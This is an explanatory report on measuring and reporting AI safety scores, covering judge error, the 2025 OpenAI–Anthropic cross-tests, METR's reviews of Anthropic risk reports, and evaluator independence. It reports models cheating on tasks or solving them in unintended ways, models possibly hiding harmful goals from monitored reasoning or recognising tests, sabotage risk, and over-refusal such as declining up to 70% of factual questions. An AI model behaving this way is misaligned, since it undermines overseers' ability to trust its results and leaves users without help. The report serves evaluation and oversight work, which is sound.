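| Threshold | Require a higher grade for harm, which removes 6 borderline flags | 98.6% |
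| Publication | Try five equally good prompt sets and keep the one that seems to cause the fewest false alarms | About 15 flags by chance alone, or 98.5% |

The first two choices together would give 12 flags in 2,000, or 99.4%, with no change to the system.

A developer also has a commercial interest in a high score, so its staff may check a disappointing result more closely than a good one. Suppose they reread only the 20 flagged responses and correctly remove the 5 false alarms. The score rises to 98.5%, further from the true 97.5%, because the unsafe responses that the judge passed still count as safe.

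### A model that grades its successor

A developer may use one of its own models to judge the next one. The judge might give familiar phrasing higher scores, although the evidence for this in safety tests is weak. It is a more serious problem if the developer also used the judge's verdicts to train the new model.

In the original example, the judge caught 15 harmful responses and missed 10. Suppose training removes every kind of harm that the judge can recognise and leaves the rest. On the same prompts, the successor gives only 10 harmful responses, so it is safer, but the judge passes all 10. The judge still raises about 5 false alarms, so the developer publishes "99.5% safe" when the true figure is 99.0%. Correcting the score with the judge's old error rates would make it less accurate, because the estimated unsafe rate would fall to about zero. The developer would need people to label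 the successor's responses.

One documented case comes close. In a test that was part of a 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4 judged itself, another Claude model and four OpenAI models.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise of August 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual errors and scheming. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for sycophancy, help with misuse and similar behaviour in long simulated conversations. Both companies relaxed some of their external filters for the tests. Newer models have since replaced all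 of those tested.

The findings mostly agreed with what the companies already believed. OpenAI had also found internally that its reasoning models performed well, and it said the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its research priorities. The outside tests added scenarios that OpenAI described as specialised, such as ones testing whether a model would leak evidence of wrongdoing to the press.

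Anthropic published some results that were unflattering to its own models. Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as those models. If Claude Opus 4, the judge, favoured its own family, the effect was too small to put that family ahead. The judge did not see which model it was scoring, except in rare cases where a model identified itself.

OpenAI's tests also showed weaknesses in the Claude models. The models were more likely than o3 to answer a harmful request phrased as a question about the past, and they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in the factual accuracy tests.

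In a jailbreak test with 60 questions, each in about 20 variations, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the errors, OpenAI's staff attributed most of the gap to the automated grader. It made mistakes on every model but more often on Claude, typically when the model redirected a request instead of refusing it flatly. In one case, a landlord asked for a professional way to turn away families and disabled people. The grader counted Sonnet 4's flat refusal as a success and Opus 4's list of lawful screening criteria as a failure.

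OpenAI had therefore built a grader whose errors favoured its own models, apparently without intending to. It found the problem because staff read the responses, and it disclosed it even though the raw scores put its models ahead. But reading apparent failures misses harmful responses that the grader passed, so the corrected comparison is still incomplete.

The choice of prompts could have the opposite effect. For its test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations in which people had attacked specific models, and it had designed the set to probe its own models. Claude did better than o3, as OpenAI expected.

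Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that automated scoring of long, unusual conversations is "not completely reliable", though they found it most consistently reasonable for serious misuse. They also said the absolute scores were not meaningful, because these depended heavily on a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 starting prompts. They considered clear differences between models more informative.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

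Outside reviewers can also examine the developer's whole argument, including its unpublished evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done this several times for Anthropic.

In the first, a pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, samples of test data and written answers to a checklist of assumptions. To check for misrepresentation, METR also asked to interview staff who had not seen those answers, but it had done only one interview when it published. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

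Researchers can look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, but this works less well if training has taught the model to keep its reasoning looking innocent. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model to do this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

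An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. These were the significant ones:

- A model might pursue harmful goals without ever writing them down in its reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning could miss them.
- Opus 4 might recognise tests without showing it, which would weaken Anthropic's assessments of its behaviour more than the company claimed.
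- Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models.

METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had not behaved this way. This argument is reasonable for Opus 4 but gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes.

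METR continued its reviews in 2026 with two of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, one for each version it received. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the earlier version, which shows what it thought of the report before any revisions. In May, METR (2026) also published two reviews of the section on risks from automated research in Anthropic's February risk report.

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" in February to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed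 their review but did not redact any of it.

METR had far more access when it reviewed another section, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. She describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that point.

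METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

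The measurements are consistent with both readings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes a doubling, and the estimate includes models that Anthropic finished after July. METR also found that human researchers still controlled the process and mostly used AI as an assistant, which fits its view that the risk was low.

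Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. The public therefore depends on one outside organisation's judgement instead of the developer's.

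### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. The consulting firm Accenture was the first partner.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. This arrangement is separate from the November assessment,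 which began earlier.

NDTV describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third, currently METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

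Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. That is a clear improvement on the terms for the October review.

OpenAI has promised similar access but, as far as public reports show, has not yet placed an evaluator inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that OpenAI released six reports on unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September and said it would publish them regularly. These can reveal problems that a safety score does not show, but OpenAI still decides what goes into them. Reuters found that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

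### Are these evaluators independent?

Developers choose their evaluators and decide what those evaluators can see. Anthropic also pays its evaluator, Accenture, directly, and has a separate business relationship in which Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter calling for minimum standards of independence. They said evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and their payment should not depend on their findings. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools is hard to reconcile with the first standard.

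METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that free use of the companies' products and work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship". Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations.

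Anthropic replies that funding should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. The November review also gives some evidence that METR can publish unwelcome findings. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic planned to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time it reached the threshold, so METR's doubts had practical consequences. But this evidence comes from a company that agreed to a review, and nothing comparable exists for companies that refuse.

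Outside evaluators may also share the developer's blind spots. METR's estimate of the speed-up used Anthropic's own version of a capabilities index, and its productivity figures came from interviews and informal polls of Anthropic's staff. If the index is misleading, METR's conclusion may be wrong in the same direction as the company's, much as automated judges can make the same mistakes. A reviewer can limit this problem by questioning the developer's assumptions, as METR did in the pilot, where it found one that needed correcting. Evaluators with different training would help more than another team with the same background. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report.

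The shortage of evaluators may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. An expert told NPR that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. SecureBio agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release and reduced the scope of its tests, but then received only four days. Under a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years and plan to work with other evaluators and developers. Money can expand the field, but people with the right expertise have often worked alongside the staff they would assess, and training others takes time.

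### What an outside evaluator adds

A second automated judge can only score the responses it is given. An outside evaluator with enough access can ask why the test has no prompts about medicines, whether the developer ran four other versions, and how it trained the model. The evaluator can also check whether the safeguards used in the test are also on in practice. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, but no judge could have found it by reading responses from a test with the filters on.

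Even with access, an outside evaluator who used the developer's judge would still need human labels to correct the judge's errors, and 1,000 prompts would still be too few to rule out rare failures. If the developer redacts the evidence, readers must also trust the evaluator's judgement.

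## How to report a safety result with its limits

Most people who rely on a safety score see only the number and whatever the developer published with it. An outside evaluator with access to the company can ask why the test skipped a topic, but an ordinary reader won't notice the gap unless the developer lists what the test covered.

### What to publish with the score

Ten pieces of information would let a reader work out how much a figure such as "98% safe" can support.

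| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | "Safe" can mean refusing, causing no harm or keeping to a company's policy |
| The system's version and which safeguards were on | An update or a filter can change the rate |
| The prompts and where they came from | Easy or familiar prompts raise the score |
| The judge, with its version, rubric and settings | Changing any of these can change the score |
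| The judge's error rates and the calibration set | The same 20 flags can come from very different systems |
| The spread across judges and repeated runs | A single result looks more settled than it is |
| A confidence interval and what it covers | Many intervals leave out the judge's errors |
| Results by topic and severity | An average can hide a cluster of failures or one very serious failure |
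| What the developer did not test | Readers may assume that the score covers it |
| The result that would have changed the decision | Otherwise a developer can present any result as good enough |

Fiedler's checklist covers the judge's errors and the interval in more detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, also recommends reporting the evaluator's relationship with the developer, since readers may want to discount a result from someone with a stake in it.

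The wording of a claim matters most when a developer uses a convenient measure as a proxy for safety. A model that refused every question about suicide would have a perfect refusal rate but would also turn away people in a crisis. Anthropic regards such a refusal as a failure in itself, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A developer that counted refusals should therefore write "refused 98% of harmful requests" and leave out the word "safe".

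Safeguards need particular care because a refusal raises the score in a safety test but can hide what a model can do in a capability test. Testers therefore often switch safeguards off when they want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Access to tools matters too. Ryan reports that, after incidents in its own evaluations, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. Scores from before and after that change may describe different conditions.

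Developers also need to say whether they used the test prompts to improve the system. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR about a cycle in which companies test a model, fix the problems and test it again before deciding whether to release it. Afterward, the model may handle the test prompts better than new ones.

Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators who adjust a test's settings to reserve 20% to 30% of the items for the final result, as a rule of thumb (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Best Practice*, 2026). The same logic applies to developers who adjust the model. If the developer in the running example held back 250 of its 1,000 prompts and the judge flagged 5 of those responses, the score would still be 98%. The interval for the flagged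 share would widen from 1.3%–3.1% to 0.9%–4.6%, but it would describe prompts the developer had not used to make the fixes.

The developer should also say whether its interval applies only to the prompts in the test or to the wider population of similar prompts, which is what readers usually want to know about. *New Report*, an announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for a model's accuracy on test questions. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 prompts always produce a harmful response and the other 980 never do. The unsafe rate on those 1,000 prompts is then exactly 2%, and repeating the test would give the same result. The rate on similar prompts is less certain, because another 1,000 might have included 12 or 30 that produce harmful responses.

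Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. If another model answers 87 correctly, the intervals overlap, and there may be no statistical reason to think it is better. Overlap is only a rough guide, though, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real. The developer should therefore publish an interval for the difference itself, which here would be 4 points, plus or minus about 10, if the two sets of results were independent.

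Repeated runs show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time, as well as how much its results vary by chance. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers describe running AI agents five times on each task. Two agents can have the same average score even though one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different ones each time. A developer can try to fix the first agent's weak spots or keep it away from those tasks, but has no such set of tasks to work from for the second. The researchers also want developers to report how serious the failures are.

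The developer should set its threshold before it sees the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and asks developers to define which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability. In its invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory test would be strong evidence against expert-level skill, while a higher score would call for more testing. A safety test can work the same way. If the developer in the running example decides beforehand that the true unsafe rate must be below 3%, it cannot quietly accept an upper limit of 3.4% afterwards.

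Some details, such as a working jailbreak, are too dangerous to publish, and public test questions can end up in the training data of later models. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies and the system's developer. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive details to an independent third party and printing that party's statement in the report. Readers then know that someone outside the company has seen the missing evidence.

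### Where the existing guidance stops short

Several organisations have written guidance on testing and reporting. According to Ryan, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* prioritises defining the measurement before the test, checking AI graders against human judgement and reporting uncertainty. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft, AI 800-2, which NIST opened for public comment in January 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

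| Guidance | Written for | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests of how safely a model behaves | AI graders that agree with people, statistical uncertainty, test settings | A company's recommendations |
| NIST (AI 800-2) | Automated benchmarks, mainly of capabilities | Uncertainty, test details and data, qualified claims | Voluntary draft |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Automated tests by outside evaluators, mainly of capabilities | A judge validated against people, safeguards on or off, uncertainty, signs of evaluation awareness | Advice |
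| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Chemical and biological benchmarks | 28 items, including the judge's model, its agreement with people, intervals and results that would disprove the conclusion | Researchers' proposal |
| European Commission (code of practice) | General-purpose AI models | Valid and reproducible evaluations | Voluntary |

Much of this guidance concerns what a model can do, whereas a figure such as "98% safe" describes how it behaves. The international network's guidance explicitly excludes refusal tests, tests of a model's tendencies and the interpretation of results. Most of its advice still applies to safety scores, but a developer could follow all of it without defining "safe".

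The network recommends comparing the judge with people on a representative sample, but when harm is rare, the developer also needs to include extra harmful responses. An example in STREAM uses a random 10% of responses, which would be 100 in the running example. At a true unsafe rate of 1.4%, about a quarter of such samples would contain no harmful responses. In those samples, high agreement would not show how much harm the judge misses.

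Under STREAM, a developer that never validated its judge can also get full credit on the validation item by briefly explaining why. This is consistent with the aim of McCaslin and colleagues, who intend the standard to measure the quality of the reporting and not the quality of the test. But a company that advertised a high STREAM score could give the impression that its results were accurate.

The EU code requires more effort from testers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities. The methods must match what likely misusers could do and reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers. A reporting checklist cannot replace these requirements, because they apply to the test itself.

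Results may become harder to compare as organisations design more of their own tests. ANSI's *NIST seeks comments on new AI evaluation framework* (2026) describes a later NIST draft that helps them build assessments around their own goals. A tailored test can suit its purpose better than a general one, but outsiders can learn little from its score if they don't know the prompts or the scoring rule.

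### What developers disclose

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three model reports with STREAM. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published the reports, on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting separately, and then the whole team settled any differences. All three had helped write STREAM, so they were not neutral about its value, but they invited the companies to challenge their findings.

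At least one report partly met each of 16 of the 23 criteria that the team counted. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing in full how testers drew out the model's abilities, and naming results that would disprove the conclusion. The companies also left out information that their competitors reported. On a virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals.

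OpenAI gave the virology questions in a format with a single correct choice, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later used the harder format it recommends, in which a model must find every correct choice. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but readers also needed to know that the easier one might hide progress.

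Anthropic's report included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with only 33 questions. A score near 50% on a test of that size has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, even if the questions are independent. The report gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required planning or only recall.

The 2026 system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include several of the ten items, such as a description of the prompts and a note that the public product's extra safeguards were off. Anthropic says its grading is conservative, so readers know the likely direction of the judge's errors, but they would need the false-alarm rate to adjust the score. Google's documentation for its Gemini models has separate assessments of content safety and advanced capabilities, according to Business Standard, so readers can at least tell what kind of test produced each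 result.

Reporting a score to many decimal places can make it look more precise than it is. Anthropic would need nearly 80 million independent responses to establish the second decimal place of Fable 5.1's 94.67% with 95% confidence. About 200,000 would give a margin of 0.1 points. A summary should round the score to match its margin, but a data file can keep the extra decimals because other researchers may need them for calculations.

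Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a list of corrections, which is a good habit. The company found that the model had solved 11 problems in an unintended way on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. After it blocked the leaks and ran those problems again, 8 of the answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The change implies that the test has roughly 1,250 problems, so chance alone gives a margin of almost 2 points. Publishing the correction lets readers see what went wrong, though the change in the score is too small to affect their view of the model.

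### Results that do not support the conclusion

A developer can fully disclose its results and still draw a conclusion they don't support. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes this criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Part of Anthropic's argument rested on a survey about the use of its model. METR found that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

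An unsupported conclusion can still be true. In other reviews, METR has agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but criticised parts of the reasoning. But a reader who has only the published argument can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one. METR also stated that its own review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models and did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a missing comparison can weaken an argument. Google concluded that the model did not have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities, but compared its test scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, which Gemini beat on three of the six tests and may have matched on the other three. The comparison somewhat favors Gemini, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. Even so, the scores do not obviously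 support Google's conclusion.

Google could reasonably reply that answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than making a weapon, so a model might beat experts on the questions and still fail to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. But then the tests can do little to show that a model is safe once it passes them. The developer would have to explain what other evidence supports its conclusion and what result would change its mind. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that commercial deadlines make this harder, because teams often test a model and interpret the results in a rush before its release.

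The conclusion may also depend on how the developer counts attempts. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, with one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Both figures are valid, but the higher one is more relevant if users can try repeatedly and pick the best result, and the lower one if the model has to work unsupervised.

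METR faced a similar choice in June 2026, when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model had cheated on some tasks, and METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those attempts. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

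The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If METR had published only one, with an ordinary confidence interval, the interval would have covered chance variation but not the choice of scoring rule. Publishing all three lets readers see that the scoring rule affects the estimate more than chance does. Developers could report safety scores the same way when the result depends heavily on how they treat borderline responses or missing verdicts from the judge.

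AI agents add more of these choices because they use tools and can take many actions in a row. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who also vice-chaired one of the EU code's working groups, told NPR that moving from a single model to a larger system, and then to several agents together, adds sources of variation at each step. A score for such a system therefore needs a longer description of the test than a score for a chatbot.

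### One number, the cost of labels and trust

Developers have practical reasons to publish a bare percentage. A customer has to choose a product, and a manager has to approve or stop a release. Many people who use the results aren't technical. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluations increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance.

A report can still give one main number, but it should fit the reader's decision. Someone who needs to limit harm should look at the upper end of the interval for the unsafe rate. Suppose one system has a headline safety score of 98% and an upper limit of 3.4% on its true unsafe rate, while another has a score of 97.5% and an upper limit of 3.0%. The first system has the higher headline score, but a cautious buyer has better evidence for the second. The report should also show the buyer the topic where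 each system scored worst and any severe failures.

Human labels cost money, especially from specialists, but a developer can use them sparingly. In the original version of the running example, people could read all 20 flagged responses and a random 300 of the 980 that the judge passed. They would expect to find 15 harmful responses in the flagged group and about 3 in the sample. Scaling the 3 up to all 980 gives roughly 10 missed responses, for a total of 25 harmful responses, or 2.5%. The interval for this batch would be about 1.7% to 4.3%, without allowing for variation across other prompts.

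At three minutes each, those 320 labels would take one person 16 hours. In one of STREAM's invented examples, three experts each spend eight minutes grading every answer, which would bring the total to 128 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a company releasing a major model, but it may be too much for a small outside evaluator. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends disclosure in proportion to a system's risk and likely impact. A tester who cannot collect any labels can publish the number of flags, say that nobody validated the judge, and make no claim about the true unsafe rate.

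Developers may also fear that being open about uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, some presented with a numerical range or a statement in words that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

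These results favour an interval over a vague warning. They leave some doubt about whether the same holds for AI companies, which have a commercial interest in their figures and may start with less trust than a public broadcaster or a statistics office. Readers should also rely less on a score when it is weak, for example when they learn that all 20 flags could be false alarms.

Competition is a more serious problem. If one developer publishes "98% safe" and another publishes a range that goes as low as 96.6%, the second may lose customers even though it ran the better test. A shared reporting standard could fix this where individual honesty does not, because every developer would have to publish the range.

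Long lists of caveats can bury the important ones. A useful caveat changes the estimate, the width of the interval or the kinds of use the result covers. The table contrasts general warnings with specific ones for the running example.

| General warning | Specific caveat |
|---|---|
| The judge may make mistakes | The judge wrongly flagged 4 of 400 harmless responses, so every flag in the test could be a false alarm |
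| Results may vary | Two other judges flagged 12 and 45 of the same responses |
| Real use may differ from the test | The judge flagged 14 of 100 responses about medicines, and a health app would get many more such requests |
| The model may recognise tests | The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 17% of runs |

General warnings apply to almost any evaluation, so a regular reader learns nothing from them. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that its grader had made more mistakes on Claude. This caveat was specific because it changed how readers should interpret the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

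### Rewriting "98% safe"

The developer in the running example could replace its headline with the statement below. The judge's error rates and the interval come from the version with 500 calibration responses, and the other details are invented.

> **Probably no more than 3.4% of this model's responses to prompts like these break the developer's policy on harmful content.** The developer ran version 2.1 once on each of 1,000 new English prompts, written by its policy staff on ten topics, with the output filter off. The judge, a language model whose version, settings and rubric appear in the appendix, flagged 20 responses. On other responses from the same model, it caught 70 of 100 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4 of 400 harmless ones. After correction for those errors, the 95% interval for the rate on similar prompts is 0% to 3.4%. Fourteen of the 20 flags concerned medicines. The judge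 graded none as severe, but a test of this size could miss severe failures as common as 1 in 250. Two other judges, whose error rates are unknown, flagged 12 and 45 of the same responses. The test did not cover long conversations, other languages or attempts to get past the safeguards. The developer had decided in advance to release the model without the filter only if the upper limit was below 3%, so the filter will stay on.
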